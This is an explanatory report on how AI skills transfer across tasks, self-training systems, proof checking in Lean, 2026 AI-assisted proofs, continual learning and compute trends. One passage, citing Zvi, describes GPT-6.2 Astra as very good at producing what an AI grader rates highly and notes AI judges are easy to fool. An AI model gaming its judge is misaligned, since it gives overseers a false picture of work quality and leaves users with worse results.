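Both versions became far better at maths, but the one that learned by imitation lost more than half its score on the other language tasks. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces, while imitation pulls it towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing open models. For most of those that did well at maths, the gains had not carried over to other subjects, and reinforcement learning again transferred better than imitation. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports the same contrast, but found only limited gains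 outside maths even after reinforcement learning.

For other reasoning tasks, the transfer ratio after reinforcement learning is 20.8/26.1, or about 0.80. Much of this comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without ACPBench, the ratio is about 0.37.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues later trained the same base model on maths problems from the same collection. It scored 54.3% on ACPBench before training, compared with the 10.7% the first team had measured, and 66.1% afterwards. Since the two teams' results agree for the trained model but differ widely for the untrained one, much of the apparent gain in planning probably came from how the first team ran or marked the test.

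The later experiment also had more mixed results. Training on maths raised Qwen's score on programming problems from 29.4% to 35.3% and on graduate-level science questions from 42.4% to 47.3%. But its scores fell from 30.9% to 22.7% on using software tools and from 66.2% to 59.6% on following instructions. Training Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same maths problems had the opposite effect on several tests. Its tool-use score rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, while its planning score fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. Whether maths training helps with another task therefore depends on both the model and the task.

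### Other subjects, games and conversation

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 32 billion weights on six subjects, one at a time, with 3,000 problems each. Scores in maths, programming and science improved readily after training on other subjects. Scores in logic, table reading and "simulation" (mainly working out what a program will do without running it) improved a lot only after training on the same subject.

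In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Their logic problems are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows the change in each test score, in percentage points, after training on 5,000 problems of one kind.

| Training subject | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
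|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic raised the maths score almost as much as training on maths did, but training on maths raised the logic score only a little. Both teams suggest that pretraining had included a lot of maths but far fewer logic problems, so almost any later training could bring out the ability in maths.

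The order of training matters too. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on maths, its science score fell by 12.9 points. When they trained on maths first, the model scored 2.5 points higher in science than one trained only on science.

Researchers disagree about how much training on maths improves other skills. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks maths among the least useful of six subjects to train on. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on maths raised them by 5.0. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranks maths as the best of four subjects and reports that training on database queries harms performance in maths. However, it compares statistical bounds on accuracy instead of the scores themselves, and it covers a different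 set of subjects.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play against itself at noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game. Its average score on eight tests, six of them in maths, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games contained no maths problems.

To find out which habits had carried over from games to maths, the researchers used another AI model to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through possible cases in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. In poker, that might mean considering what happens if it folds and what happens if it calls. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, so some habits seem to transfer much better than others.

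Models that had already received further training gained much less from the games. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason at length improved by 1.4.

Training a language model on conversation can raise its maths scores. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 chat prompts, with a separate model judging the quality of each reply. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. Training on maths problems instead raised it to 79.8%. Because the two gains were so similar, the model probably didn't learn much new maths from either kind of training.

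### Latent skills, answer formats and leaked questions

A latent skill is one that a model acquired in pretraining but rarely uses. Later training can make the model use it more often, and on a test this looks the same as learning. Cheng, Hao and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which maths scores rose substantially even when the rewards were random or the training set was a single problem. These effects were often large in Qwen models and much smaller in others, so the heavy use of Qwen in transfer experiments is risky.

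Researchers can look for latent skills by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did this with the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Qwen3-14B-Base solved 15.7% of the problems in a single attempt before training on maths and 33.5% afterwards. Within 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 90% and the trained model 83%. The exam has only 30 problems, so that is a difference of two problems. Answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some successes may have been lucky guesses. Still, the original model could apparently reach many of the solutions that training made more common.

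Training can also do more than bring out skills the model already uses often. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training on maths raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The model may have learned something new or started using a strategy that had been extremely rare.

Another problem is that a marking program may reject a correct answer because the model put it in the wrong place. Training on almost anything with a similar answer format can fix that. In the experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues, the untrained model got about 10% on multiple-choice science questions for which random guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

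Before training, the same model scored about 40% on MATH500, although Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% and *SPIRAL* reported 73.4%. After training on the four subjects, it scored between 58% and 66%, still below the other teams' figures for the untrained model. Much of the apparent transfer to maths in the table above may therefore come from learning how to present an answer.

Better formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement. Yin and colleagues found that chat training reduced reasoning errors on MATH500 from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%. Before that training, only 1.8% of answers had correct reasoning but bad formatting. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) uses school arithmetic problems as a check, because the model already formatted those answers properly. Reinforcement learning on counterexamples to mathematical statements raised its arithmetic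 score from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone brought no improvement. This seems to be real transfer, but between closely related subjects.

Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. The problems in MATH500 come from a collection published in 2021, so later models may have been pretrained on them and their solutions. A model that has partly memorized an answer can then score higher after any training that makes it work more carefully.

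An exam written after a model's release is less likely to have leaked into its training data. Yin and colleagues also averaged results from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, the last of which took place after Alibaba had released Qwen3. Chat training raised the average from 7.7% to 11.7%, while maths training raised it to 14.3%. Chat training therefore gave about 61% of the gain from maths training, compared with 93% on MATH500. Leakage may explain some of the difference, but the AIME problems are also harder, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on other subjects generally improved results less on harder tests.

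### Transfer between agent tasks

Experiments with agents are a useful comparison because an agent has to take many actions in a row and deal with the results. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports modest gains in most environments the agents had not practised in. But one model's score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after the model was trained in BabyAI, a simple grid world.

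Practice at one task can help a model a great deal on another with a similar goal. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), practice at one kind of price negotiation raised a model's score on another from 0.174 to 0.491. But practice at a calendar task roughly halved the model's score on one of the price negotiations.

However, how similar two tasks look is a poor guide to whether practice at one will improve the other. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested agents in a simulated science laboratory. Practice at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared the agents better than practice at household chores, although the chores looked much more like laboratory work. The researchers attribute this to the amount of information an agent has to sort through and the difficulty of planning ahead. When they added irrelevant details to the training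 tasks, the agents did better in unfamiliar environments.

Training on varied tasks improves other skills more reliably than training on any particular subject. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found larger gains in maths from 20,000 programming exercises spread over four kinds than from the same number of one kind. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that practice on a mixture of six subjects beat practice on any single subject they tested. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that training a general agent on about 2,000 tasks in many simulated applications raised its scores on two other agent tests by 7.8 and 9.8 points.

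*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) proposes that agents handle unfamiliar tasks by recombining skills they have practised. An agent that can search files, run a program and read an error message might fix a fault in software it has never seen. If so, ten well-chosen skills could be enough for hundreds of tasks, but an agent that had never learned to read error messages would still get stuck on tasks that require it.

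### Two explanations of broad progress

New models may improve at many things at once because skills transfer, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, or because laboratories train them on many tasks, as in its "contingent" world. If skills transfer, each generation of models should also get better at tasks nobody has trained them on. If they don't, scores on such a task should stay low until developers add it to the training, and then rise quickly.

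Epoch AI suggests testing whether skills transfer by using an unusual benchmark whose questions have not leaked. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects that new benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make transfer look weaker than it is.

Controlled experiments are a small version of this test, because researchers know exactly what they added after pretraining. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that training on other subjects improved logic performance only 5% to 17% as much as training on logic did. The range was 9% to 14% for puzzles and 71% to 94% for maths, but latent skills and answer formats are more likely to have inflated the maths figures than the others.

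For training after pretraining, the evidence favours the explanation that models improve at many skills because laboratories train them on many tasks at once. Epoch AI notes that companies are investing heavily in specialised practice environments for particular industries, which fits this explanation. However, they might also do so if each environment improved many other skills.

Pretraining is much better evidence for transfer, because every skill that developers add later builds on it. Progress has most likely been broad because pretraining provides a wide base of shared skills and developers then do a great deal of separate work on top of it.

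This conclusion is less certain for the leading models. Most of these experiments used models with between 1.7 and 32 billion weights and a few thousand training problems, while the largest companies train on far more. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found nearly the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion weights. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots on some tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for, which suggests that transfer may be stronger in the best models. This is weak evidence without knowing what related material was in its training data.

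Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle stops developers from training on every kind of task. But if learning one skill does little to improve others, developers have to pay for each improvement separately, and broad progress will last only as long as they can afford the training.

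## Learning and reasoning without human guidance

Broad progress would cost developers much less if AI systems could train themselves. Researchers have built systems that learn without human examples or choose their own problems, but each still depends on people for part of the process.

### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero, the classic example, taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore hundreds of continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training on the finished games then adjusts the network so that its first guesses better match the moves selected by the search, and its estimates of the winner better match the actual results. The next search starts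 from better guesses, so it tends to find even better moves.

The program began by moving at random. DeepMind reported in 2018 that the program trained for nine hours by playing 44 million games of chess against itself. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so the practice never became too easy. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

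People supplied the rules of the game, the learning method and thousands of specialised chips. The rules were crucial because they let a computer simulate any game exactly and determine the winner without human judgement. No such rules exist for a sales meeting, and a simulated customer may buy when a real one wouldn't.

### Learning from automatic checks

Mathematics and programming have a similar advantage, because a procedure such as a proof checker or a software test can often check reliably whether an answer is right. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained by reinforcement learning without human-written solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers in the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps,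 although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of this after pretraining.

This kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A collection of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and somebody has to keep finding harder ones.

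### Systems that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one language model both invent problems and solve them. Each problem concerns a short computer program. The model may have to predict the program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the program checks the answer, so nobody has to write an answer key.

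The model also earns a reward for inventing problems. If it solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the reward is 1 − *p*, but a problem it never solves earns nothing. A problem it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. Starting from a single trivial program, the system raised a Qwen coding model's average on maths and programming tests by about 10 points, to 50.4%. That was slightly better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. A Llama model gained only about 3 points, so latent skills in Qwen probably explain part of its larger gain.

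*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does without the program as well. One copy of a model writes maths questions and another copy answers each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct. If a fraction *p* of the answers agree with it, the reward for the question is

1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

which is highest when *p* is one half. Three rounds raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on maths tests by about 6.5 points. But as the questions became harder, the most common answer was right less often, falling from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. More and more of the training was teaching the model to repeat its own mistakes.

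SPICE (2025), a system by researchers at Meta, gets around this by letting the copy that writes the questions consult documents that the other copy can't see, so the answers come from a source outside the model. Most systems without such a source soon stop improving, according to a review by Zhang and colleagues. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, uses human-made benchmarks to decide which versions to keep. A 2026 successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, changes the evaluators along with the agents.

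| System | Source of the problems | What settles the answer | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | The rules of the game | The rules |
| R1-Zero | A collection | Stored answers and software tests | Problems, answers and a pretrained model |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Running a program | The kinds of problem and a pretrained model |
| R-Zero | The model | Agreement among its own answers | The choice of subject and a pretrained model |

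In every case, people also design the learning method and provide the chips. The three language-model systems are first pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, so "zero data" in this field means no human data after pretraining. Only AlphaZero learned without any human examples, and it could play only board games.

### Training on a model's own output

A model that learns from text written by models can get worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. Rarer kinds of text disappeared from the output first, and later models eventually produced repetitive nonsense.

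Sampling alone can cause such a loss. Suppose each document the current model writes has a 1% chance of mentioning a certain rare disease, and a new model learns only from 100 of these documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the new model can't learn about the disease, and neither can any later model that learns only from its output.

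Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that such experiments throw away the human data after the first generation, which no sensible developer would do. They kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data every time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times as large as after one. If the data accumulate instead, the error never exceeds the first generation's by more than a factor of

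1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

The reply shows that real data can prevent collapse, but a model can avoid collapse without improving. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of machine-made data could stop larger training sets from producing better models.

Checking the output makes a bigger difference than diluting it. A checker that keeps only the correct solutions adds information the model did not have, namely which of its attempts were right. AlphaZero learned entirely from its own games without collapsing because the rules determined every result. Developers are running short of good human text, but Genewein and colleagues think they may get past this fairly smoothly by training models on the results of their own actions, in simulations and in the real world.

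### Proposing, checking and revising

A checker is also useful after training, when a system is trying to solve a new problem. The system can propose an answer, check it and use what went wrong to revise it. Even without any revision, repeated attempts can achieve a lot. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 is right is

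1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

About 495 of the 500 answers will still be wrong, so one picked at random has only a 1% chance of being right. A perfect checker would find a right answer whenever there is one, which is 99.3% of the time. A checker that mistakenly accepts one wrong answer in a hundred would accept about five wrong answers along with the five right ones, so an accepted answer would have only about a 50% chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer works if the mistakes are all different, but it fails if the model makes one particular mistake more than 1% of the time.

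The attempts also have to be independent. A model with an average success rate of 1% may always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the other 99. Five hundred attempts at any of those 99 would then be no more likely to succeed than a single attempt.

Checking each step is far more efficient than checking only the finished answer. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each one. It would get the whole proof right in one attempt out of ten billion. If it can check each step before moving on, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 100 altogether.

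Models are much less reliable when they check their own work. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models without outside feedback could not correct their own reasoning and often made it worse when they revised it. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stopped helping after a few rounds.

Mathematicians now have an excellent proof checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small part of Lean called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel is sound, no error in the rest of the software, however complicated, can get a false proof accepted, so an AI can write the proof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, therefore tells users that they need to trust only the kernel. The kernel could have a bug too, but programmers have written several versions in different languages,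 and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

### The proofs of 2026 and what people contributed

AI systems solved a series of famous mathematical problems in 2026, with very different amounts of human help. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was not surprised. He said in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* that there are too many polynomials for people to check, but a machine can check them easily.

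The Riemann hypothesis is a much harder problem. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann used the zeta function to study how prime numbers are distributed. He proposed that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from a set mathematicians already understand, lie on a single line. In August Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove this but had found a related, weaker result while trying. Claude had tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches. According to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, the people in charge did little more than encourage it, for instance by telling it to "keep going". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from these approaches to the hypothesis.

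On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. His own contribution was substantial. As a student, he planned to work on the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool that might be useful. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, which depends on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the work to the right setting, after which "Claude began to leave me in awe". He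 admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, without anyone checking its 17 million lines by reading them. Volunteers first confirmed that Lean's standard library stated the hypothesis correctly, that the code ran without errors, that its final theorem matched the library's statement exactly, and that several independent checkers accepted every step. The first and third checks were necessary because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis.

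OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991 that even when waves focus very sharply, they do so only briefly. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The AI proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that it relies on a new auxiliary equation. The models produced the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026).

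People contributed to this result mainly before and after the proof. Mathematicians had posed the problem, connected it to others and developed the field over 35 years. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes how OpenAI then published the proof and left researchers to explain it. In the same release, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long computers must take to solve certain problems.

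Human work also lay behind other results. OpenAI announced in September that its models had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on the same problem, using a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude translated an existing human proof into Lean with only occasional instructions about what to do next. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

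Mathematicians still have to understand the new proofs. A written draft of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with three AI systems. As of 22 November, the guide derived the hypothesis from thirteen statements that it did not prove outright. A much shorter Lean proof, of 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November. Lean can check that proof too, but no program can check whether an explanation would help a mathematician see why the hypothesis is true.

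### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

Researchers disagree about whether training against a checker teaches a model to reason in new ways or only makes it use its existing abilities more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models solved more problems with hundreds of attempts, much as Qwen did in the later AIME experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models more efficient but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

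Liu, Diao and colleagues found the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given. So the answer may depend on how long the training lasts and how much the model already knew about the task.

The two sides also disagree less in practice than their wording suggests. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so every proof is "present" in the original model in a trivial sense. In the example of the ten-step proof, suppose there is no checker for the separate steps. If training raises the model's chance of finding each step from 10% to 50%, its chance of getting the whole proof right rises from one in ten billion to about one in a thousand. Each step was already well within the model's abilities, but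 the whole proof was out of reach in practice before training and takes about a thousand attempts on average afterwards.

The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that a complete AI system can find reasoning that nobody had written down. They don't show how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning, since the systems also had better pretraining, a huge number of attempts, a checker and, in Alpöge's case, an expert guide. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published some evidence that pretraining matters. He uses log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each next fragment of text on average, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on a set of OpenAI's own code. The company's systems began solving open mathematical problems once it moved to a model at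 about 0.76.

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next fragment rose from 40% to 47%. Prediction improved only modestly, given how much more the models could do. But Pachocki also notes that reasoning at length makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. Perplexity therefore misses much of what reinforcement learning might add.

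If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities, a model that trains itself will eventually reach the limit of what it learned in pretraining, and further progress will require a better pretrained model. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, the model could keep improving for as long as it can find suitable problems and check its answers.

### Work without a reliable checker

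Most human work has no equivalent of Lean. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Developers can reward a model millions of times for passing software tests, but they can't evaluate business strategies that often.

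In a July 2026 experiment, researchers gave leading AI agents six days, thousands of dollars and the research questions from two unpublished papers about machine learning. The agents could search the literature, run experiments and write up the results. The scientists who wrote the original papers scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6, as R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* reports. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs and struggled to get out of dead ends. They could write code that ran, but they had no test for whether their results were interesting.

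Even an expert may be unable to check an AI's work. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, published in The Future of Being Human, the academic Andrew Maynard describes spending two days working with Claude Fable 5 on a paper in his own field, then three days rewriting it himself. He preferred his version but began to wonder whether he was just attached to an old-fashioned idea of what a paper should be.

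AI judges can provide millions of verdicts on open-ended work, but they can be as easy to fool as the one the Center for AI Safety tried. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is exactly the combination one would expect from training against an imperfect judge.

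In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the best reply to the argument about the chasm. He concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he argues that methods researchers develop on checkable tasks prove useful elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other things. AI research itself has many checkable measures, so Patel expects progress there to improve AI at everything else.

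Patel quotes Cindy Wu's objection that finding a measure that a model can't cheat is most of the work. Patel answers that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

These would be good tests of the ability to learn, but a high score wouldn't make up for not knowing what a particular client likes. Patel's argument gives better reason to expect AI to improve at open-ended work than to expect the chasm to close. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the results, have also risen fast. So AI is improving quickly at both kinds of work, but they have no common unit of measurement, which makes it hard to say how fast the chasm between them is growing.

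### Learning after release

A person who makes a mistake can avoid it the next day, but a language model without continual learning may make the same mistake for every user until its developer releases a new version.

One solution is to keep training the model while people use it, but this tends to erase older skills, because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two weights, and its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Both weights are 1, so the network correctly outputs 2 for an old task with the inputs (1, 1). A new task has the inputs (1, 0) and the correct answer 3. Training on the new task raises *w*₁ to 3 but doesn't change *w*₂, because its input is zero. The network now outputs 4 for the old task, although weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks.

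Mixing in old examples solves this small problem, and developers do much the same when they add a skill to a language model. It becomes expensive if the model has to relearn some of everything whenever it learns one new thing. Another method, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017 as elastic weight consolidation, discourages changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. Training minimises

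error on the new task + (λ/2) × the sum of *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²,

where *w*ᵢ* is the old value of a weight, *F*ᵢ is an estimate of how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. Too high a value prevents the network from learning anything new.

Commercial systems mostly avoid the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. An agent can write notes and reread them later, which takes little computation but loses anything it didn't write down. It can also keep a long record of its work in its context, the text that a model takes in before it produces the next fragment. The standard transformer compares each fragment with every earlier one, so a record twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons. A record of a new employee's first year would also be far too long to reread before every task.

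The third workaround is for developers to train a new version on newer data. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November, so a user might wait ten to twelve weeks for an improvement. The new version would also be meant for users in general, since a company is unlikely to retrain its main model because one accountant prefers a different layout. Putting that accountant's confidential files into weights that everyone shares would also be risky.

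Researchers have made progress on updating a model's weights with less forgetting. In a 2025 experiment at Meta, ordinary training on new facts reduced a model's score on an older question-answering test by 89%. When the researchers changed only the few specialised memory entries that the model used most for the new facts, it learned as much and the older score fell by 11%. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues let a model read a demonstration of a new skill and then trained it to give similar answers without the demonstration. These answers stayed close to the model's usual way of writing, so it forgot much less than a model trained to imitate the demonstrations directly, and it could learn several skills in succession.

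These methods work for a handful of skills or a batch of facts. Years of varied experience would be much harder to handle, because small losses add up. If each update erased 0.1% of what remained of an old skill, the model would lose 63% of that skill after 1,000 updates. A model that learns on the job also has to select which experiences to learn from. A programming agent can use tests, but an agent working for a manager may see only that a colleague stopped replying, so the lack of a checker limits continual learning as well.

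### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI tests measure how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar task, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. He co-founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs them. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things out, and plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize released the test in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*.

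The gap closed within months. ARC Prize scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.8% on 9 July, GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September and GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. By November, models from Google and Anthropic were also above 97%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares how quickly models and people learn. About 500 members of the public had played the games earlier, and the human standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded the rules, positions and plans in a compact shorthand of its own. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people even after it could win the games.

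Memory strongly affected the results. In the standard version of the test, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% this way at its highest level of reasoning effort and 17.5% at a low level. When OpenAI's software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, including none. Preserving this reasoning raised the score more than increasing the effort did, so better ways of storing experience may bring large gains even if the model's weights never change.

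This is impressive learning, but the games are easier to learn from than most of life because the same action always has the same effect and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI. The company's training may also have included similar games, which could help explain the sudden rise. What GPT-6 Astra learns during a game does not change its weights, so it starts every game with the same weights, whereas a person brings experience from earlier games.

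## Extending past trends into the future

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100% within a year, too suddenly for a useful trend line. People who give dates for smarter-than-human AI mostly rely on quantities that have grown more steadily, such as the computing power developers use or the length of the tasks AI can finish. They must assume that this growth will continue and that AI will gain the rest of human abilities as the measured quantity grows.

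### Growth in effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method gets the same result with a third of the computation, a company's existing chips can do the work of three times as many. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it grows when either one improves.

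Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware about 2.5 times a year for the last decade. Algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient each year. For example, the computation it takes to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen by roughly two thirds a year. The factors compound, so the yearly growth is

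1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

A small change in the yearly rate makes a large difference over a decade. By some estimates, algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would raise the yearly factor to 22.5 and the ten-year factor to 33 trillion. If instead algorithms improved threefold a year, and better chips and higher spending together raised physical computing power only 2.5 times a year, effective compute would grow 7.5 times a year, or about 560 million times in a decade.

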